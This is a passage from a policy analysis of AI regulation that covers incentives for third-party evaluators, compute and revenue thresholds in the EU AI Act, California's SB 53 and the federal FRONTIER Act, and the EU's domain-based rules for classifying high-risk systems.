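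Bounties undermine themselves. Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator $2 million more than superficial testing, and the government pays $20 million for each unsafe system caught. Companies learn which regulators are thorough and behave safely when dealing with them. The thorough regulators then have nothing to catch and cannot recover the extra $2 million, so they cut back on testing, and the companies become reckless again.

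Suppose the government pays each regulator $10 million but withholds the money if it discovers a miss. If 60% of a superficial regulator's clients are unsafe, the regulator misses all of them, and the government discovers half of the misses, the regulator loses an average of $3 million per client, which is more than the $2 million it saves by testing superficially. If the government discovers only one miss in ten, the average loss falls to $600,000 and superficial testing pays again. Vigilant incentives therefore depend on the government's ability to recognise a bad evaluation, which requires some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

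The government can test regulators before a disaster happens. It can repeat a random sample of evaluations, or give regulators a model it already knows to be dangerous and see which of them notice. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such checks can change behaviour a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants. Plants normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

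The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. A smoke measurement is also much easier to repeat than a months-long investigation of an AI company. Still, the experiment is the best available evidence that the problem comes from letting companies choose and pay their auditors, and that a regulator can fix it without doing all the audits itself.

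California's advisers propose that licensed verifiers turn the state's standards into tests and send regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would make an unfavourable report much harder to hide. CalMatters reports that the advisers also suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to verifiers. This would keep Hadfield and Clark's private regulators but remove the developer's choice between them, which would reduce some of the competitive pressure to make tests cheaper.

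### Who opts in, and whether it makes them safer

Companies keep voluntary promises unevenly. Twenty pledged to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris in February 2025, but eight still had not done so ten months later. Most of the largest American developers had published one.

The most systematic study covers promises that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for securing models against theft was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

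Because the scores rely on public disclosures, a company that protects its models well but says nothing publicly about it gets a zero. The study therefore measures whether outsiders can verify a promise more than whether the company kept it. Verifiability matters almost as much to a regulator, which can do very little with a promise nobody can check.

Neither count shows that volunteering makes a developer safer. The same pattern would appear if safer developers were more likely to opt in, which economists call selection, or if opting in changed how developers behave. If the pattern is all selection, a voluntary scheme helps the regulator decide where to look but makes no developer safer, and forcing the remaining developers to join may not help either. If opting in does change behavior, the developers who stay out would gain most from being required to join.

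Voluntary schemes can also attract the worse performers. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental programme of the US chemical industry. Members tended to pollute more than comparable non-members, and they reduced their pollution more slowly after joining. The programme at that time had no real penalties for members who ignored it, so a company with a bad reputation could join and change little. Before SB 53, AI developers likewise faced little real penalty for ignoring their own safety frameworks.

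Counting incidents would not settle the question for AI, because developers that invite scrutiny find and disclose more problems. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several vulnerabilities that would otherwise have stayed unknown. A company that refused outside reviewers would have had fewer problems on record, but its system would have been less secure.

A better comparison would follow the same developers before and after they were required to undergo scrutiny, which will be possible when Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028. If developers that had never volunteered for an audit then fix more of their problems than those that already had audits, the audits are probably responsible. But there are only a handful of large developers and the technology changes every few months, so the effect of the audits will be hard to separate from everything else that happens in those years.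 Random assignment would give a clearer answer. A state that already assigns verifiers could also choose at random which models get the longer evaluation, as the researchers in Gujarat did with plants.

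## Assignment by model scale and developer size

Developers accept or refuse voluntary audits for many reasons besides risk, so a regulator can learn little about risk from their choices. A regulator that assigns regimes instead sorts systems by features it can observe. Laws aimed at the most capable AI models mostly use training compute and company size.

### Sorting by a visible trait

The economist George Akerlof worked out the logic of assignment by observable traits in a 1978 paper on welfare payments, *The Economics of "Tagging"*. A government wants to help people who cannot earn much, but it can observe only what they actually earn. If it guarantees everyone a minimum income, it needs high taxes, which discourage work. If it pays only groups in which poverty is common, such as elderly or disabled people, it can give each of them more for the same money. But poor people without the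 tag, which here is group membership, then miss out, some comfortable people with it get money they don't need, and everyone has a reason to acquire it.

Tagging AI systems by risk can be much better than applying a single standard, even though the regulator will still evaluate some safe systems too strictly and some risky ones too leniently. Take the 100 systems from the earlier example, one with a 1% chance of being unsafe and 99 with a 0.01% chance. The best single standard was no evaluation, and a regulator who could identify the risky system would save about $9 million. Suppose an indicator flags the risky system 80% of the time, along with five of the safe ones. The average flagged system then has about a 0.15% chance of being unsafe, which warrants four weeks of evaluation. Evaluating only the flagged systems costs about $2.3 million and prevents about $7.3 million of expected harm,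 so the regulator gains $5 million. If the indicator flags 20 safe systems instead of five, the gain drops to about $2.2 million.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out what a regulator should look for in an indicator:

- It tracks risk, so that systems above the line are more dangerous on average than systems below it.
- The regulator can measure it early, before release and preferably before training, while precautions can still help.
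- Outsiders can verify it without seeing trade secrets.
- Measuring it is simple and cheap.
- A developer cannot easily change it without also changing the risk.

They also want the indicator to rise with a developer's resources, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them.

Few indicators do well on every point. The number of users affects how much damage a failure could do, but nobody knows it before release. Capability tests measure risk more directly, but a developer may be able to keep its model's score low on a particular test, and tests go out of date quickly.

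### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

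Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under half of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. To reach 10²⁶ with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run costs roughly $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. They used an optimistic rental price for chips and left out salaries and experiments, so the full cost of developing a model is much higher.

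Training compute does well on most of the criteria for a risk indicator. A developer can calculate it before training starts from the planned size of the model and its training data, and has to do so to budget for chips. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold also gets a less capable model if it uses the same training method.

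The link between compute and risk is weaker. More compute predictably reduces a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Greater capability tends to mean more risk, because people can misuse the model for more dangerous purposes and will rely on it more. These three links are imperfect, and if each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5. Some abilities also appear suddenly as loss falls, and some failures become rarer as models get more accurate. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", although they consider it the best available for a first look.

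### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should trigger scrutiny but should not decide whether a developer may release its model. In their view, the cruder an indicator is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. The developer of a model that exceeds the threshold would have to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could require a few precautions from the start, such as protection against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

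Regulators in other fields already use measurable thresholds to decide when a fuller risk assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

Many AI rules should have no compute threshold. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

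When compute is used as a filter, a false alarm is a fairly small burden, because a harmless model above the compute threshold only has to go through an evaluation, which can correct the mistake. But a dangerous model below the threshold is never evaluated unless something else brings it to the regulator's attention.

### Who is covered

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

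California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (statute text from Counsel Stack). Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft borrowed most of its definitions from SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which closely resemble one another. The Illinois law adds outside audits (Transformer, *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*).

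| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Size test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the full duties | Publish transparency reports, report incidents; large developers also follow a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
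| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending | Depend on the tier | Bill before House committees |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 10²⁵ | In the June framework behind it: $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Test for serious risks, publish safety plans, give outside evaluators access, report incidents | Private draft; Anthropic has promised changes |

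The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. The Section-by-Section Summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the bill would displace.

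Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a package including the bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that elections have since given Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

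Anthropic's draft has no formal status. The company shared it with a few congressional offices, and Politico revealed it on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

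### What a compute line misses

Developers keep needing less compute to reach the same capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, the requirement falls tenfold in a little over two years, so a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in the autumn of 2024 would now need about 10²⁵. Increasingly capable models will therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold, even if no developer tries to avoid it.

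The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. By the company's own figures, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

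DeepSeek also used R1 for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. It fine-tuned six small open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Distillation takes very little compute. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on four billion tokens of another model's output takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁵. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability, but the compute used to train the larger model doesn't normally count towards the smaller model's total.

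Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, complicates the choice of which compute to count when measuring a model's scale. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text. Later fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so leaving it out made little difference. In July 2025 xAI said that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. Counting only pre-training could now miss half of the total. Lawmakers in California and the drafters of the FRONTIER Act chose to count later training as well. A recital in the EU AI Act goes further and includes compute used to generate synthetic training data.

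Even a complete count of compute doesn't measure how capable a model is. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as multiplying training compute by five to 20 would. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

Compute spent when people use a model poses a different problem because it changes what the model can do without changing how it was trained. Larger token budgets had this effect in AISI's cyber-range study. This compute is far too small to affect whether a model meets a legal threshold. Generating 100 million tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one part in 470,000 of its training compute. Regulators therefore have to test the model with a large token budget, because adding this compute to the training total would not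 solve the problem.

Specialised models can be dangerous with much less compute. A model trained on genetic sequences might help design a pathogen even if it has no general language ability. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent and covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A purely biological model could therefore fall outside the bill however much compute it used.

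Compute has some use despite these problems, because a developer with a much larger budget can use the same efficient methods and will usually still get a more capable model. Compute is therefore a better guide to which models are most capable at a given time than to whether a particular model is dangerous.

### How many models cross the lines

Growing training budgets push more models over a fixed compute threshold, even as falling compute requirements let some capable models stay under it. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a leading developer would cross the EU's threshold less than two years before California's, which is ten times as high.

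By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, including between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. An article on JD Supra cites another projection of around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It also notes that few companies have publicly disclosed exceeding that threshold, so even the current number is an estimate.

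Giving every model above the EU's threshold the 7.8-week evaluation from the worked example would cost a total of $80 million to $239 million by the end of 2028, based on Kumar and Manning's forecast. The industry could easily afford that, but finding enough qualified evaluators would be harder.

A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models roughly stable. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer could not be sure whether a planned model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors trained in the meantime. A relative threshold would also stop covering models of a given size as larger ones appeared, even if no one had shown that the smaller ones were safe.

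### Developer size

A size test mainly limits the burden on small developers. A company with thousands of engineers can support a safety team and an annual audit more easily than one with 20. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act use this argument. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," Representative Scott Franklin said, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

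Developer size is a weaker guide than model scale to how dangerous a model is. Large companies tend to have more powerful models and more users. But exempting small companies removes scrutiny from some of the companies that the threat of a lawsuit deters least, because, as Shavell described, they may have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause.

Revenue thresholds have tended to rise. California's lawmakers raised the one in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million before passing the bill. An earlier Anthropic proposal used about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June uses $500 million in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development.

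A threshold based only on revenue misses laboratories that raise billions from investors before they sell anything. The federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had this gap because its binding requirements applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (*AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a Canary Institute commentary, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion while publishing almost nothing about its work. The commentary credits the FRONTIER Act with closing the loophole, because the lowest tier has no revenue requirement and the higher tiers count spending.

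The bill closes only part of this gap, because its higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A company with no revenue therefore stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two. The table applies the rules to four hypothetical developers. Each offers its models in the EU and the United States, gets all its revenue from AI, and has had no change in its finances for three years.

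| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $20 million revenue and $100 million AI spending a year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory that gives its model away: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $4 billion spending | Covered | Basic duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Mid-sized company: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $1 billion revenue, $3 billion spending | Covered | Full duties | Middle tier | Covered |
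| Market leader: 10²⁷ FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion spending | Covered | Full duties | Top tier | Covered |

The laboratory has spent $12 billion in three years, which meets the spending threshold for the top tier, but the FRONTIER Act would not require it to have even a safety framework. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the top tier would contain about five companies.

It is also unclear whether the rules cover a start-up that builds on someone else's large model. Suppose it fine-tunes an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This seems to exclude the start-up, but the law also counts the original training run toward the total. The FRONTIER Act's wording is at least as unclear. Unless this is clarified, a company could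 fall under the lowest tier after spending a few thousand dollars on computing.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, attacked Anthropic's draft bill the day after it leaked. He asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A month earlier, he had called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly at the frontier and accused them of wanting evaluators to police competitors behind it, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

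The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations no longer marks the frontier. Only a few models had crossed it when EU legislators agreed on the figure in December 2023. If the largest training runs have since grown fourfold a year, they are now 64 times larger. Many start-ups can also now afford a run at the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years. If that continued, a run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3 million today.

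Anthropic's June framework would cover those start-ups only if they met both its compute test and its size test. The size test requires $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, far more than a typical start-up has. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the combined test as covering a small number of companies. Sacks's objection is much stronger against the EU AI Act, which has no size test. It would also apply to Anthropic's draft bill if the bill left out the size test. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the test as part of the framework but does not say whether the draft bill includes it.

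Anthropic's published reply, from Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, dealt with other criticisms: state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm that triggers that power, and whether the draft took account of the summer's incidents (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). More relevantly, when Sacks accused Anthropic of harming start-ups in October 2025, Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect them could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

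Sacks's question about the frontier also leaves the purpose of the threshold open. A regulator watching for dangers that nobody has seen before should raise the threshold as models grow, because those dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. If the aim is instead to catch any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as smaller models gain that ability. Such a model does not become harmless when a larger one appears, although better defences might reduce the danger.

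A capability trigger would apply the strict regime to any model that showed a specified ability, such as completing a realistic cyberattack, so regulators would not have to guess how much compute a dangerous model needs. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a capability threshold over time, because the compute needed for dangerous models may fall. But a regulator can apply a capability trigger only after someone has tested the model, which would be too late for precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Used alone, the trigger would also require testing every model, and a developer that tested carelessly could miss the ability that would have brought its model under the strict regime. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would use capability tests after the compute filter, to decide which safeguards a model needs.

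Thresholds can last longer if someone has the power to adjust them. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to amend its threshold as technology changes. California's legislature removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust who counts as a covered developer. Anthropic's framework calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. But its draft bill contains almost no power to make new rules, according to the legal analyst Charlie Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

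The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds every two years, but officials could only raise them. Raising a threshold makes sense if, for example, models just above it prove harmless or cheaper chips bring many small companies under the rules. The bill would also require officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower a threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, officials could not extend the rules to similar models without a new act of Congress. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recommends instead that officials be allowed to lower the compute threshold but not raise it.

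## Assignment by deployment domain and use

A regulator can assign evaluation regimes by deployment domain, the area in which a system operates, or by the task it performs there. The same software may be harmless in a marketing department but affect who gets a job in a personnel department. Training compute and company size don't capture this difference because they reflect how much effort went into a model.

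The formula for the best length of an evaluation leads to the same conclusion. The system in the worked example warranted 7.8 weeks of testing when it could do $1 billion of harm, but it would warrant none in a setting where it could do only $10 million.

### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Newsom made this argument in September 2024 when he vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required companies to test AI models costing more than $100 million to train, and to limit any risks they found (Fortune, 2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards for "even the most basic functions". He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give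 the public a false sense of security. If he was right, a size threshold subjects some low-risk systems to strict evaluation and exempts some dangerous ones.

The bill's defenders can reply that some harms don't depend on the declared use. SB 1047 was about catastrophes, and someone who wants a chatbot's help with a cyberattack won't tell the supplier, nor will a thief who steals a model declare a use for it. California Compute, a website that defends the bill, quotes an open letter from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of leading AI companies, who considered it feasible for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms. The site responds to the worry about small models by arguing that California could have passed the bill and widened it later.

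Newsom's objection is strong for harms like unfair hiring, which a model can't cause by writing recipes. It is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because the same model can also help an attacker if its safeguards fail. A year after the veto, Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, which includes a compute threshold.

### How the EU decides what is high-risk

The EU AI Act has the most detailed domain-based rules, which are separate from its compute threshold for general-purpose models. They apply to AI systems, the finished products that people use, and classify some as "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the rules in July 2026 and postponed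 these duties.

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that this route should cover only AI that affects the safety of such products. Under the Omnibus, software that serves only convenience or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

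A system can also be high-risk because of what it is for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential services, including credit and public benefits;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

Under Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also do at least one of the following: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The law firm activeMind.legal points out that a system that profiles people can never use this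 exemption. A program that converts job applications into a standard format could therefore qualify, but one that predicts from personal data how well each applicant will perform could not.

The provider decides for itself whether this exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before release, show the document to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration but removed two of the required entries, including a short summary of the provider's grounds. The public can still see which condition a provider relies on, but no longer its reasons for thinking the system meets that condition.

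The last step is the conformity assessment, in which someone checks that a high-risk system meets the requirements.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | An outside body, or the provider if it has fully applied official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in the other seven areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under most of the listed safety laws | Whoever the product law requires; the provider may do it where that law allows and official standards cover all the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
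| Machinery | Set by machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

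A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers will therefore never need an outside evaluation under these rules. Its domain determines what it must check and document, but the company does the checking itself. A high-risk label adds a lot of required evidence, but in seven of the eight areas it does not require an independent evaluation.

### Where the developer still chooses

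Providers have considerable influence over which regime applies, even where it is formally assigned by domain, partly because they define the system's intended purpose. The Omnibus states that a system has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A company that makes battery-monitoring software could sell it as a way to prevent fires or to make batteries last longer. If the company describes its purpose as extending battery life, the software counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people.

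According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines do not let a provider avoid the high-risk label with a disclaimer or a narrow description if people will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines were still a draft in late July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

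Article 6(3) in effect lets providers choose a lighter regime at very little cost. Claiming the exemption is free, so the main deterrent to a false claim is the penalty. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for smaller companies. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a study of German start-ups, cites an estimate that compliance for one high-risk product costs a company with 50 employees between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year. If such a company has a turnover of €10 million, its fine cannot exceed €300,000. Even at the lower cost estimate, the fine alone would deter a false claim only if the company expected at least a 72% chance of being caught. An authority can also deter false claims by making companies comply or withdraw the product, but only if it notices the problem.

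Manufacturers can also keep the option of assessing their own products when they add high-risk AI. The law on the product must already allow this for manufacturers that apply official standards, and they must also apply standards that cover the AI requirements. A manufacturer can therefore avoid an outside assessment even if the product is high-risk because its law requires one.

A provider can also disclaim responsibility for what others build. Normally, when another company turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, that company becomes the provider, and the original provider must supply documentation and access for testing. Under the European Union's amended text, the original provider has no such duty if it clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A provider can easily make this statement, and a company that ignores it has to pass an assessment without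 the original provider's help.

A new EU prohibition that took effect in December 2026 relies much less on declared purpose. It bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies even if the provider never intended such images, if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A regulator can test for that by trying to produce the images. The high-risk rules could use the same approach, but like a capability trigger, it works only after someone has tested the system.

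### How reliably people can classify systems

A domain-based rule works only if people can tell which domain a system belongs to. In March 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 systems that companies used. For 40% of them, it was unclear whether they were high-risk. Most of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety law.

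The appliedAI Institute's later study covers 628 German AI start-ups and uses the final text of the Act. The percentages below include the unclear cases in the total.

| Study | Sample | High-risk | Not high-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| appliedAI, 2023 | 106 systems | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | 628 start-ups | 23% | 66% | 11% |

The high-risk share is between 18% and 58% in the first study and between 23% and 34% in the second, depending on how the unclear cases turn out. The final law is probably clearer than the drafts, but the two studies also counted differently. The second study found 2,451 uses of AI and classified each start-up by its riskiest use, so a start-up with one clearly high-risk product counts as high-risk rather than unclear, even if its other products are hard to classify.

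The same method weakens the study's main finding. In 2021 the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that this does not hold for German start-ups, because a quarter of those it could classify were high-risk. But the Commission estimated a share of applications, not of start-ups. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all the uses would be high-risk, within the Commission's range. The researchers also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption, which would lower the share further. They expected the Omnibus to change only the timetable, but the final version also narrowed the definition of a safety component.

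Some cases were unclear because the researchers took their descriptions from the start-ups' websites, which left out important details. One company sold sports clubs and clinics software that tracks human movement on video, and it was unclear from its website whether the software could also identify people. An authority could resolve such cases by asking the company. Other cases depend on how the customer uses the software, so better documentation from the developer would not resolve them. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind turbine. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

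In *Self-Service or Not*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built an online questionnaire to help people classify their own systems under the Act, and gave it to 78 employees of an industrial company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven used it while researchers observed, and only half of the ten who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using it without help. The other 67 used it alone, and 21 of them had trouble with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about product safety law. To answer it, users must know when each of about 20 laws requires an outside assessment.

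The term "safety component" also caused confusion, partly because EU machinery law defines it differently, so an engineer who knows that definition could misclassify a system without noticing. Several of the observed participants also misjudged the prohibited practices because they considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. People with broad or unfinished products found the questions hardest.

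Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but did not check whether the 67 employees' answers were correct, so some of the 46 who reported no difficulty may have been wrong. A regulator would learn more by giving the same systems to several national authorities and counting how often they disagree.

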